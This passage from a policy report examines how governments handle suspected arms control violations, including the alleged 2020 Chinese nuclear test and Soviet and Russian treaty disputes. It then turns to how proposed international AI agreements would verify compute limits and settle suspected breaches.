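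The comparison is hard to interpret because so much else changed at the same time. The Cold War ended, the agency, embarrassed by Iraq, had begun looking for hidden sites, and inspectors gained powerful new methods of analysing samples. Any of these changes could have encouraged governments to share intelligence or discouraged states from building secret plants. The outcomes are also hard to measure, because researchers cannot count briefings that have stayed confidential, and a fall in suspected facilities might mean that states had become better at hiding them.

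### Influence over the inspectors

Governments decide what to tell the IAEA, and they have little reason to report their friends. Carnegie and Carson compare this power to a spigot that states can turn on and off. The United States shares the most intelligence with the agency. *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of their book, says that this has brought more scrutiny of Iran and less of American allies such as Pakistan. Pakistan is a weak comparison, because it never joined the NPT and the agency has far fewer rights there. But the agency cannot easily correct for such a bias, because it does not know what governments have withheld.

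Russian diplomats began to complain of "intelligence-driven" safeguards, and according to Hibbs, Iran took up the phrase. In late 2012 Iran's ambassador accused the West of using the agency to intrude on the national security affairs of developing countries. Days earlier, officials from a country hostile to Iran's nuclear programme had leaked a document about nuclear weapon yields to the Associated Press. Hibbs thought the agency had probably already seen the document and debated whether it was genuine. Governments often blur or trim the images they give the agency, which protects their sources but makes forgeries harder to detect.

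The IAEA can defend its reputation by rejecting bad intelligence, as it did over Iraq in 2003. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, concludes that sharing intelligence is risky for both inspectors and intelligence services, but that effective verification depends on it. Inspectors still cannot control when they receive evidence. Western intelligence services told the agency about Syria's secret reactor only after Israel had bombed it.

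## The alleged Chinese nuclear test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had expired the day before his speech. Inspectors have no right to visit the Chinese test site at Lop Nur, in Xinjiang, whereas they visited Iran's Fordow plant a month after the public accusation about it. Outside experts have had to judge the US claim mainly from a faint tremor recorded by a seismic station in Kazakhstan.

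### The charge and the end of New START

Most of the speech was about New START. The treaty, signed in 2010, allowed a single five-year extension, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. DiNanno (2026) argued in the full text, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, that prolonging the treaty's limits would not have served the United States even if the law had allowed it. The treaty covered no Chinese weapons and left out thousands of shorter-range Russian ones. He expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030 and called for a new agreement that took account of them. He also quoted Iklé's 1961 article on the need for violations to have consequences.

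DiNanno raised the alleged test near the end, while explaining Donald Trump's promise the previous October to test American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He said that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests and had prepared for some with yields in the hundreds of tonnes of TNT. He also said that the Chinese military had hidden the tests because it knew they broke China's commitments. He gave a date for only one test and offered no evidence for it. *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*, by Hansler and Atwood, cites a former senior official who said the government had declassified the information.

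### A treaty that is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. By February 2026, 187 states had signed it and 178 had ratified it, but it cannot take effect until all 44 named states with nuclear technology ratify it, and nine have not. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed (Rombach 2026, *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*). Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

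International law still obliges a state that has signed a treaty not to undermine its purpose. The United States and China have also observed voluntary moratoriums since their last acknowledged tests, in 1992 and 1996. A secret explosion would break these commitments, but the United States has no treaty in force that it could suspend in response, so it could only end its own moratorium.

The treaty also leaves "explosion" undefined. The United States holds that the treaty prohibits any self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert at Middlebury College, told NPR in *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026) that China and Russia may think it permits very small ones. But Daryl Kimball maintains in *The CTBT at 30* (2026), remarks published by the Arms Control Association, that all five recognised nuclear powers share the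 American interpretation. If China does hold the view Lewis describes, it could have conducted a very small test and still believed its denial.

Although the treaty is not in force, an organisation in Vienna already operates its monitoring network of more than 300 stations. The network can reliably identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. The negotiators expected other procedures to deal with smaller explosions. *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (Floyd, 2026) lists these as consultation, on-site inspection and confidence-building measures. Floyd, who heads the organisation, said that none could formally begin until the treaty took effect, though states could take voluntary steps sooner.

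Osugi (2026) writes in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* that, if the treaty had been in force, the United States could have asked China for an explanation, directly or through the organisation, and then requested an inspection near the source of the tremor. Osugi adds that China might have avoided suspicion by giving notice of large conventional explosions, as the treaty encourages. But that provision covers blasts above 300 tonnes, and a much smaller one could have caused this tremor. The treaty also leaves the final judgement about any event to its members rather than to the inspectors, so Washington and Beijing might still have disagreed after an inspection.

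### The seismic evidence

Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave the first details at a Washington think tank on 17 February and repeated them in Geneva on 23 February. The station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 GMT. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test*, Yeaw called it a "probable explosion" based on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes. He said the signal indicated a single blast and was not typical of mining. The event was far smaller than ten known Chinese tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996, which had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 (RCTWG, 2026). Even the weakest of those shook the ground over 100 times as strongly.

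The test-ban organisation at first seemed to contradict the American charge. On 6 February Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, said the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the day of the alleged test, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this. On 17 February, after Yeaw had given the time, Floyd (2026) announced that the network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart", which were too weak for the organisation to determine their cause with confidence. Osugi finds the change hard to explain, but the statements are compatible because a network can record a tremor without being able to identify it.

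NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, independently found the same signal. Arms Control Today quotes its finding that the compressional waves, which push and pull the rock in the direction they travel, were strong compared with the shear waves, which move it from side to side. Explosions tend to produce that pattern, but small earthquakes can too, especially when analysts have good data from only one station. Ben Dando, who leads NORSAR's seismology work, told NPR that he could neither confirm nor deny a nuclear test (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026).

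The location is also uncertain. Yeaw placed the event at Lop Nur, but the coordinates Floyd published are more than 100 kilometres from the former test site, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. NORSAR cautions that nobody can locate the event precisely from the available data, so the discrepancy does not clear China of the allegation.

Rombach takes the evidence more seriously than NORSAR does. He thinks the first signal may have been a nuclear explosion in an underground cavern and the second the cavern's collapse. But the two locations Floyd gave are about 60 kilometres apart, which is too far for the second event to have been the collapse of the same cavern unless the locations are badly wrong. In that case, they cannot be used to place either event at the test site.

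Other searches have not settled the matter. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, reprocessed three days of data from the monitoring network because the news reports he relied on gave a date but no clear time zone. He compared the recordings with the waveforms of known events, a method that can detect tremors too weak for routine processing. He found 30 candidate events across a wide area around Lop Nur, 12 of them on 22 June, but did not identify any as a nuclear test. Most occurred during working hours and near places with a history of activity, so he suspects mining and other industry.

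Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared pictures of the site's northern tunnels from March 2020 and three days after the alleged test. They saw no significant changes, but an explosion could have happened elsewhere on the site or left no visible trace. Osugi points out that nobody had announced detecting radioactive particles or gases, which would be direct evidence of a nuclear explosion.

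### How large the explosion might have been

DiNanno accused China of using decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity so that much less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock and the tremor looks like that of a smaller explosion. SpaceWar reports that Yeaw estimated the yield at 10 tonnes for a nuclear explosion, or the equivalent of five tonnes of conventional explosive. Both figures assume no cavity.

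The table multiplies the 10-tonne estimate by published decoupling factors. The figures for large cavities come from a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which Arms Control Today summarises. Kitov gives the figure for tunnels, which comes from experiments with conventional explosives.

| Where the explosion took place | Reduction in apparent yield | Implied nuclear yield |
|---|---|---|
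| Solid rock, no cavity | None | 10 tonnes |
| Long, tunnel-like cavity | 5 to 10 times | 50 to 100 tonnes |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 times | 200 to 400 tonnes |
| Large cavity in salt, best recorded result | 70 times | 700 tonnes |

The starting figure is also uncertain. NORSAR estimated 3 to 15 tonnes, which would imply 60 to 600 tonnes if the explosion took place in a large hard-rock cavity. This range matters because the National Academies thought tests below 100 tonnes would help mainly with safety and simple low-yield weapons, while larger ones could help a country improve its designs.

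Rombach favours the range of 200 to 400 tonnes and argues that an explosion of that size was probably nuclear, because permitted experiments with conventional explosives are smaller. This reasoning is circular, because the yield is that large only if China used a cavity to hide the explosion, and the seismic record does not show that it did. Without a cavity, a few tonnes of conventional explosive would be enough to produce the seismic signal. The United States set off 16 tonnes in a Nevada tunnel around the end of September 2026. Trevithick (2026) says in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the experiment was meant to improve detection of the kind of test the United States accuses China of conducting.

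Even a nuclear explosion of several hundred tonnes could have been an accident. China may have been testing whether a warhead would stay safe if one of its explosive components went off. Rodgers and Bermudez describe an American safety test in 1957 that unexpectedly yielded 500 tonnes and forced an evacuation.

The public evidence therefore makes an explosion plausible but does not show that it was nuclear. American officials may know more. Seismic data could not show what yields China was planning or why its military wanted to hide them, so if DiNanno's claims about these are sound, they must come from other intelligence. According to UNITED24 Media, The Washington Post reported in March that US intelligence agencies believe China has conducted a series of very small tests in recent years.

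### China's denial

China's foreign ministry called the accusation "outright lies" and said Washington was looking for an excuse to resume its own tests. On 11 February Li Song, the Chinese ambassador to international organisations in Vienna, cited Floyd's first statement in China's defence (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The statement gave China less support than it appeared to, because the network cannot reliably identify such small explosions. Six days later Floyd confirmed that there had been two tremors, which weakened China's argument further.

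On 23 February Shen Jian, China's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, said his country had never violated the treaty. He also rejected three-way arms control talks as "unfair, unreasonable and unfeasible" because the American arsenal is much larger than China's.

Rombach argues that China's failure to give a convincing alternative explanation counts against it. An innocent government might not know what caused such a small tremor, but it could release more data from its own monitoring stations or invite inspectors. China has been reluctant to do either in the past. Yeaw said China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States accepts near its Nevada test site. China and Russia also declined the Biden administration's invitation to send observers to Nevada. Accepting might have led to a request for a return visit.

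Other governments were slow to support the American charge. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) noted on 17 February that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed it. Kimball said in October that the charge still lacked independent confirmation. In the 9M729 case, the United States had won NATO's endorsement after years of briefings. On the Chinese case, it had met repeatedly with France and Britain by late February 2026, but Rombach was still urging Germany and the rest of Europe that August to assess the evidence themselves.

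### Why the charge came more than five years later

The United States made its public charge five years and seven months after the alleged test. No official has fully explained the delay, but four explanations are plausible, and the evidence for them varies.

American analysts may have needed the time to interpret the 2020 signal. ThePrint's *'Not consistent with earthquake'* quotes Yeaw as saying he had looked at additional data. Between 2021 and 2023 the United States also used conventional explosives to study what a concealed low-yield test would look like. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that the results may have helped analysts interpret the signal, which would explain why DiNanno sounded so much more certain than earlier compliance reports had. This is a reasonable inference from the dates, but it leaves a gap of more than two years between the last of those experiments and the speech.

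A wish to protect intelligence sources could explain the rest of the delay. The government had kept at least some of the information classified, and Rombach accepts that it has good reasons to withhold more. The seismic signal was hardly secret, because it came from an international station. If officials stayed silent to protect a source, it was probably the source of their information about China's plans. Although there is good evidence that the information was secret, no direct evidence shows that secrecy caused the delay.

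There is stronger evidence that officials wanted to press China into arms control talks. DiNanno made the charge in a speech calling for a broader agreement, one day after New START expired, and Yeaw asked other countries to help bring China and Russia into negotiations. Rombach does not think the timing was a coincidence. This motive explains the timing of the February 2026 charge much better than the earlier silence. Trump was also seeking a three-way agreement during his first term, which ended seven months after the alleged test. An accusation would have been just as useful then, so his officials probably either lacked confidence in the evidence or did not want to reveal it.

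Finally, the charge helped to justify new American tests. DiNanno presented Chinese and Russian testing as the reason for Trump's promise to test on an equal basis. Rombach adds that the American moratorium lets the United States resume testing if another state does so. But Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests would not include nuclear explosions, and the United States was not known to have conducted an explosive test by early October 2026. DiNanno's speech is evidence that officials used the charge to defend the policy, but not that they invented it, as China claims.

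The political motives also cannot explain why the Biden administration kept quiet. Another possibility is that officials feared that news of a major power testing in secret might encourage other countries to test. US officials had a similar fear about the effect of Israel's nuclear arsenal on other countries in 1969. This explanation fits Carnegie and Carson's argument about when governments conceal violations, but is only a conjecture.

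### Talks between leaders and proposed site visits

Newsday reported that American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 24 February, the day after Yeaw presented the evidence there. Kimball had already told Hansler and Atwood that "simply complaining about it doesn't solve the problem", and urged the United States to propose talks.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in May and September 2026, and the clearest account of what they said about nuclear weapons concerns the September meeting. A US official told CNN, in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, that Trump had supported talks among the United States, Russia and China. Xi gave him no encouragement and pointed to the larger American and Russian arsenals. CNN did not report whether Trump raised the alleged test. Its article does not cover the May meeting and was published before two more meetings that officials expected later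 in the year.

Lower-level officials had meanwhile begun to discuss visits to each other's nuclear sites. CNN reported on 6 October that China had first suggested the idea earlier in the year. The two sides had discussed American nuclear weapons laboratories and their Chinese equivalents, and the United States was willing to discuss test sites too. Most of the year's working-level nuclear discussions took place alongside meetings of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The United States was also preparing a proposal to verify that nobody was conducting low-yield tests, and might present it to that group before the end of the year.

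Trump and Xi did not discuss the visits in September, and in early October the talks were still informal and preliminary. CNN's sources expected officials to discuss the visits further before the two leaders next met, but the governments had not agreed to any visits.

China's suggestion was a notable change from its refusal to visit Nevada. The public charge may have contributed to the change, since a country accused of secret testing has a reason to appear open. But some former American officials told CNN that China often makes encouraging gestures before a summit. China also remained unwilling to discuss limits on its arsenal.

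Visits could reassure both sides about current activities, but they would be less useful for establishing what happened in June 2020. Visitors to a laboratory would learn nothing about an explosion at Lop Nur. Visitors to the test site would need to know which tunnel to examine, and China would have to let them take measurements there.

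## What the cases show about deterrence and the politics of verification

Some accused states changed their behaviour within weeks of a complaint, and others never did. The table shows when each dispute reached each channel, with the time since detection in brackets. The SALT commission dealt with many questions, so its row covers only the one about the Soviet air-defence radar.

| Dispute | Detection | Private protest | Public charge | Leader-level talks | Correction or admission | Fate of the treaty |
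|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT: air-defence radar | 1973 | February 1975 (1 to 2 years) | None; official accounts of the commission's work from February 1978 (about 5 years) | Unknown | Activity stopped in February 1975; no admission (1 to 2 years) | ABM Treaty lasted until 2002 |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | July 1983 | Late 1983 (a few months) | January 1984 (6 months) | From 1985 (about 2 years) | September–October 1989 (over 6 years) | ABM Treaty lasted until 2002 |
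| Soviet biological weapons | October 1989; suspicion since 1979 | May 1990 (7 months) | January 1984, on weaker evidence (nearly 6 years before) | June 1990 (7 months) | Early 1992 (over 2 years) | Still in force |
| 9M729 missile | Late 2011 at the latest; tests began in 2008 | May 2013 (18 months) | July 2014 (over 2½ years) | July 2014, by letter (over 2½ years) | None | INF Treaty ended in August 2019 |
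| Fordow plant | Unknown; several years before the charge | Unknown with Iran; IAEA briefed on 24 September 2009 | 25 September 2009 (several years) | Unknown | Iran disclosed the plant on 21 September 2009 but kept it | NPT still in force |
| Alleged Chinese test | Unknown; event on 22 June 2020 | Unknown before the day of the charge | February 2026 (over 5½ years after the event) | Unknown | None; China denies a test | Test-ban treaty never in force |

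The two quickest responses, in the SALT radar and Fordow cases, came before any public accusation. Fordow is weak evidence for private handling, though, because Iran was probably trying to preempt an exposure it expected.

Accusers also caused much of the delay. The United States took between seven months and two years to raise protests over the air-defence radar, the biological weapons and the 9M729. A violator can take advantage of that time, just as it can take advantage of slow talks afterwards.

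### Whether either channel brings correction

Krasnoyarsk is the best evidence that publicity gets violations corrected, and a smaller dispute also supports this claim. In December 1987 the United States publicly charged that the Soviets had moved missile-defence radar equipment to Gomel, where the ABM Treaty did not allow it. Koch and colleagues report that the Soviets had destroyed the equipment by February 1990. The 9M729 is the best evidence against the claim, since Russia deployed the missile 29 months after the public charge.

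The state of relations between the two countries may explain these results better than publicity does. In his survey of 35 years of American compliance reports, Ford finds that Moscow kept its agreements better when it wanted cooperation with Washington. He also told the Council on Foreign Relations in June 2020 that the resolution of several disputes in the late 1980s was historically unusual. Ford was defending an administration that had left one treaty with Russia and was leaving another, but his view is consistent with the timing of both Soviet corrections, which came under Gorbachev after relations had improved.

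The SALT radar case is the best example in favour of private handling. Ford describes another from 1988, when the Soviets fixed some early problems under the INF Treaty after American diplomats raised them, but did not admit that they had broken the rules. The strongest evidence against private handling is the Soviet germ weapons programme, which continued through about two years of protests.

Complying was easy when it meant stopping a radar test or correcting a procedure, but ending the germ weapons programme was a huge undertaking. Private talks may therefore look effective partly because governments use them for so many small problems.

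Private talks lose their main advantage if the accuser insists on a confession. According to Podvig and Woolf, the Obama administration apparently would not work on a solution to the 9M729 dispute unless Russia admitted the violation, even as an inadvertent one, and promised to correct it. The Soviet Union never had to make such an admission to settle the SALT questions.

### Whether publicity wrecks treaties or silence invites cheating

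The best evidence that publicity wrecks agreements is the INF Treaty, which ended five years after the public charge of a violation. But the ABM Treaty lasted 18 years after the charge over the Krasnoyarsk radar, and the United States then left it for unrelated reasons. Podvig and Woolf think American firmness over the radar probably helped to protect that treaty and to secure ratification of the INF Treaty and START.

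A treaty's survival seems to depend largely on whether the accuser still wants it. Ford says American reports had documented illegal Russian restrictions on Open Skies flights since 2005, yet the United States did not announce its withdrawal until 2020. An accuser may also use a charge for other purposes. Podvig and Woolf note that the Krasnoyarsk accusation came shortly after Reagan announced his missile defence programme, which was incompatible with the ABM Treaty. The accusation gave his administration an argument against the programme's critics.

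The Soviet decision to build the Krasnoyarsk radar, reportedly made in 1979, gives some support to the claim that silence invites more cheating. The United States had spent the previous four years settling disputes quietly in the SALT commission, and Soviet officials may have learned from this to expect a mild response. But the commission had never excused a violation of that size, and Koch and colleagues doubt that Jimmy Carter could have accepted the radar during the fight over SALT II.

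Russia's RS-24 missile is the best case for handling disputes quietly. Washington accepted it in 2007 without a formal complaint, and Ford wrote in 2020 that Russia had consistently complied with its strategic arms treaties. Russia had violated the INF Treaty by then, but it had probably begun developing the missile responsible, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s, before the RS-24 settlement. Washington's quiet acceptance of the RS-24 may have worked only because Russia got the missile it wanted and had less reason to break the limits again.

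### Disputes that never become visible

All these comparisons are limited by which disputes become public. A government that settles a dispute quietly has little reason to announce it, and doing so might embarrass the state that gave way. The RS-24 settlement, for example, barely appears in the official record, and Ford's survey lists START among the treaties Russia kept.

The publicly known cases can be misleading. Suppose a government raises 100 disputes in private and settles 70 of them. It then takes the other 30 public, and six of those end in correction. Outsiders see only the 30 disputes that private talks failed to settle, so they may conclude that private talks never work, although they succeeded 70 per cent of the time. Outsiders may also underrate publicity, because its success rate of 20 per cent comes only from the hardest cases.

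Governments can go public when they expect pressure to work, as well as when they have given up on private talks. In the nuclear cases that Carnegie and Carson studied, the United States mostly publicised programmes it expected to end under pressure, though their definition of publicity covers more than public charges. If governments tend to publicise the cases they expect to win, publicity will look more effective than it is.

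The American law requiring an annual compliance report reduces this problem slightly, since officials must report a suspicion whether or not they expect publicity to help. They can still decide what to emphasise. According to CSIS, the 2019 report drew criticism for its political tone and disproportionate attention to Iran. The State Department issued a completely revised version four months later.

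The choice of cases also helps explain why two comparative studies reach different verdicts. For the National Institute for Public Policy, Koch and colleagues examined only undisputed violations: German rearmament, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq's defiance of UN disarmament demands and North Korea's nuclear programme. Nothing deterred any of the violators. Koch and colleagues conclude that deterring a determined violator is difficult and perhaps nearly impossible, and that the United States should avoid agreements that do not clearly serve its interests.

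Podvig and Woolf, writing for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, chose the disputes over the Krasnoyarsk radar and the RS-24 and 9M729 missiles as their cases. They count two of the three as successes and judge that consultation has proved effective over the years. The RS-24 case is a success only if a settlement that lets the accused state keep its missile is acceptable. Koch and colleagues, by contrast, chose only proven violations, which left out the misunderstandings and technical problems that commissions handle best.

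Koch and colleagues admit that their sample may be skewed, but argue that states have violated nearly every arms control agreement of the past century. A treaty that was violated once may still have deterred several other violations, which cannot be counted from a list of those that occurred.

### Conditions that matter more than the channel

Evidence that a government can show to others matters most after it has publicly accused another state of a violation. Satellite photographs of Krasnoyarsk and inspections at Fordow let outsiders check the accusations, but outsiders could not check the 9M729's range. In private, an accuser can sometimes succeed with less evidence, because the accused state already knows what it has done.

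Even good evidence may narrow a compliance dispute without settling it. Podvig and Woolf cite a Soviet member of the consultative commission who recalled that his side had to concede in its talks that the Krasnoyarsk radar would be poor at tracking objects in space. They think it helped that both countries understood what the dispute was about. Koch and colleagues call the commission's talks on the radar largely a formality, with no visible effect on the outcome. Both accounts can be right, because the Soviet delegates could admit a technical weakness but had no authority to give up the radar.

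How much the accused state values the treaty seems to matter more. Podvig and Woolf consider commitment to arms control the main factor in settling disputes. Koch and colleagues stress which side has more at stake and holds out longer. They also find that governments are more likely to break agreements they accepted under duress, such as those imposed on Germany in 1919 and Iraq in 1991. But free consent does not guarantee compliance, since North Korea broke several agreements it had signed willingly.

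These explanations overlap, because a state that values a treaty has something to lose if the other side leaves it. The United States therefore had much more leverage over Gorbachev than over Putin.

There is less evidence about what leaders know. Gorbachev's inquiry into germ weapons failed partly because he relied on the officials responsible for them, and a more public dispute might have brought him other advice. But leaders who know the truth do not necessarily act on it. Koch and colleagues doubt that Gorbachev was ignorant of the Krasnoyarsk radar's purpose, since the Politburo had reportedly approved the radar. He still tried to save it for more than four years.

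An accuser also needs a response ready, and the United States often had none. Reagan asked the Pentagon to study responses to Soviet violations in June 1985, almost two years after the discovery of the Krasnoyarsk radar. Koch and colleagues recommend identifying likely violations and preparing responses before signing a treaty. This would answer part of Iklé's question about what follows detection, provided the other side believed the responses would be carried out.

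The strongest responses have also been the most dangerous, because a government that is ready to act on an accusation can do far more harm if the accusation is wrong. Koch and colleagues think the threat of military action may have been the most effective way to obtain compliance in three of their four cases. Iraq cooperated more when it was threatened with invasion in late 2002, whereas American and British air strikes in 1998 had made it less cooperative. But Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons years earlier, and the United States and Britain invaded partly because they believed it still had them.

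### Leaks, legislators and the next treaty

A US administration that handles a compliance dispute privately may not be able to keep it private for long. Outsiders were complaining about the Krasnoyarsk radar within weeks of its discovery, and the suspicion about the 9M729 leaked within months of the first private protest. If a dispute is likely to take years to settle, officials should expect to defend their silence before they have a result.

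Opponents of a new treaty can use a government's silence about suspected violations against the treaty, as critics of SALT II did. Legislators who learn of a suspected violation only after a vote may also think the government misled them, as two Republican senators suspected over New START.

Publicity about violations of some treaties can give opponents an argument against others. The Washington Times (2020) reported that the Trump administration publicised nine Russian compliance failures just before arms talks that June. The administration's envoy, Marshall Billingslea, said the compliance report was positive only about New START, but that the treaty's extension was uncertain. The Wilson Center's *Arms Control in the COVID-19 Era* describes Russian cheating as a frequent argument against New START, although both sides appeared to be complying with that treaty. The two countries extended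 it the following year, after a change of US president.

Some supporters of public charges want them to lead to tougher agreements. The Heritage Foundation's *Russian Security Agreement Violations Raise Concerns About Future Pacts with Moscow* urged Washington to educate Americans and allies about Russia's record and make the consequences of future breaches clear. Distrust can also increase demand for inspections. The INF Treaty, the first U.S.-Soviet treaty with intrusive on-site inspection, followed years of public accusations against Moscow. Paul Nitze told senators in 1988 that the treaty gave him "high confidence, not perfect confidence" of detecting a militarily significant violation.

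The accusations probably made inspections more important to the Senate, but the treaty also depended on Gorbachev's willingness to allow them. Koch and colleagues note that in 1987, ten years of inspections after the missiles' elimination had seemed enough. The inspections had been over for seven years when Russia began testing the 9M729. Koch and colleagues warn against weakening verification just because relations have improved.

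Once a violation is public, it can also block other agreements. According to Podvig and Woolf, some Obama administration officials understood that no new arms control initiative would win enough support at home until Russia resolved the INF dispute. The Krasnoyarsk radar had threatened START in the same way. Russia kept its missile, and by 2018 the Trump administration was arguing that further agreements with a country violating several existing ones would undermine arms control.

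## What draft AI agreements say about suspected breaches

No treaty limits AI training or the computing power a state may use for it. Researchers have drafted several such agreements and studied closely how each side could detect cheating by the other, but they have written much less about what a government should do once it suspects a breach. The most detailed draft contains a dispute procedure, but the United States or China could use it to block an inspection of itself.

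### Why the drafts control chips

Building an advanced AI model takes data, algorithms and specialised chips. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, but chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and leading developers need thousands of them. The chips come from very few factories. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

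A common proposal is a training threshold, which limits the total number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train one model. This number is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model will be, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

### What evidence the checks would produce

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work, from security features built into chips to interviews with staff. The table groups these and other proposed checks by the evidence they would give an accuser.

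| Check | Possible evidence of a breach | Weakness in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Chips that appear in sales records but not in the owner's declaration | The chips may be lost or broken, and the records do not show how anyone used them |
| Data-centre inspection | A count of the chips on site, with serial numbers and camera footage | Inspectors can visit only the sites they know about |
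| Checks on chip activity | Logs, network traffic or power readings that do not match the declared work | Proving the mismatch may expose secret code or data |
| Satellite and power data | A building with heavy cooling equipment and a large electricity supply | The building may house ordinary computing |
| Insiders | Testimony about hidden sites or banned work | Publishing it may identify the witness |

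*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a scheme for checking chip activity in which the operator of a data centre would log what its chips have done. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the logged work on computers that both sides trust, then calculate how much chip time is not accounted for in the log.

A data centre that runs 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days must account for 720,000 hours of chip time. If its log covers 690,000 of them, 30,000 are missing. Training a model with 10²⁴ operations takes about 280,000 H100 hours at a fairly efficient rate, so the gap is too small to hide such a run. A gap of 300,000 hours would be large enough, but a faulty log could also produce it.

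In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as already deployable, though labour-intensive and unable to monitor continuously.

Both governments could examine the same logs and count the same chips at a declared data centre, but the existence of a hidden one would be much harder to prove. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellite surveillance is reliable only for sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Sales records cover more chips but may not show where they are. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them,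 but its survey of large sites located only 15 per cent of the chips. A government that suspected a smaller site would probably have to rely on evidence from informers or intercepted messages, which it could not easily share with anyone.

### The limits in the most detailed draft

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the full text of a possible treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want governments to prevent anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until it is safe to do so, but concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in nearly every other country.

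| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Permitted training with more than 10²² operations | Needs advance notice, monitoring and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Unrestricted |
| Operating a cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |

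An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100 chip, about 989 trillion operations a second at half precision. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of these chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring would therefore be too slow for most banned training. The next table extends their calculation to larger clusters and adds their view of how easily governments could find each cluster.

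| Size of hidden cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | Could governments find it? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 4 months | Difficult at this size and below |
| 1,000 | About 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | About 28 hours | Probably |
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Easily |

A cluster of 10,000 chips could finish a banned training run before diplomats had exchanged their first messages. But Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low, so a run that only just exceeds it is not necessarily dangerous. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take the same cluster about four months, which leaves time to handle a dispute.

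The limits suit the algorithms of mid-2025, but the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has historically fallen by about two-thirds each year. In urgent cases, the head of the treaty's technical body could therefore change the limits immediately, and the change could last up to 30 days without approval from its governing council. This could create ambiguous cases, since a training run that was legal when it started might become illegal before it finished.

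The draft would also ban research into much more efficient training methods. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that some banned research might need only a few people and ordinary computers. Evidence of such research would come mostly from interviews and informers, so it might be as hard to prove as the Soviet germ weapons programme was.

### How a complaint would proceed

Article X of the draft would create a confidential office in the technical body to receive intelligence from governments and reports from insiders. Member states would have to protect whistleblowers from dismissal, prosecution and violence, and offer them and their families asylum or similar protection.

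But the same article requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. If Britain reported a hidden Chinese data centre, China would get the report. The body must also protect whistleblowers' identities, but a detailed description of a secret site may identify its author. Scher and colleagues want both powers to have all the data because they expect each to insist on checking compliance for itself. Governments gave the nuclear agency more evidence once it protected secrets better, but this rule would give them good reason to withhold their most sensitive evidence.

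Article XI sets out the dispute procedure:

1. The complaining state notifies the accused state, the head of the technical body and the Executive Council, which governs the agreement.
2. The accused state acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours and provides clarification within five days.
3. If this does not settle the matter, the complaining state can ask the Council for help. The Council can order more documents, hold closed technical sessions or call a challenge inspection.
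4. The accused state must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's call. Meanwhile, foreign officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.
5. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend stronger action.

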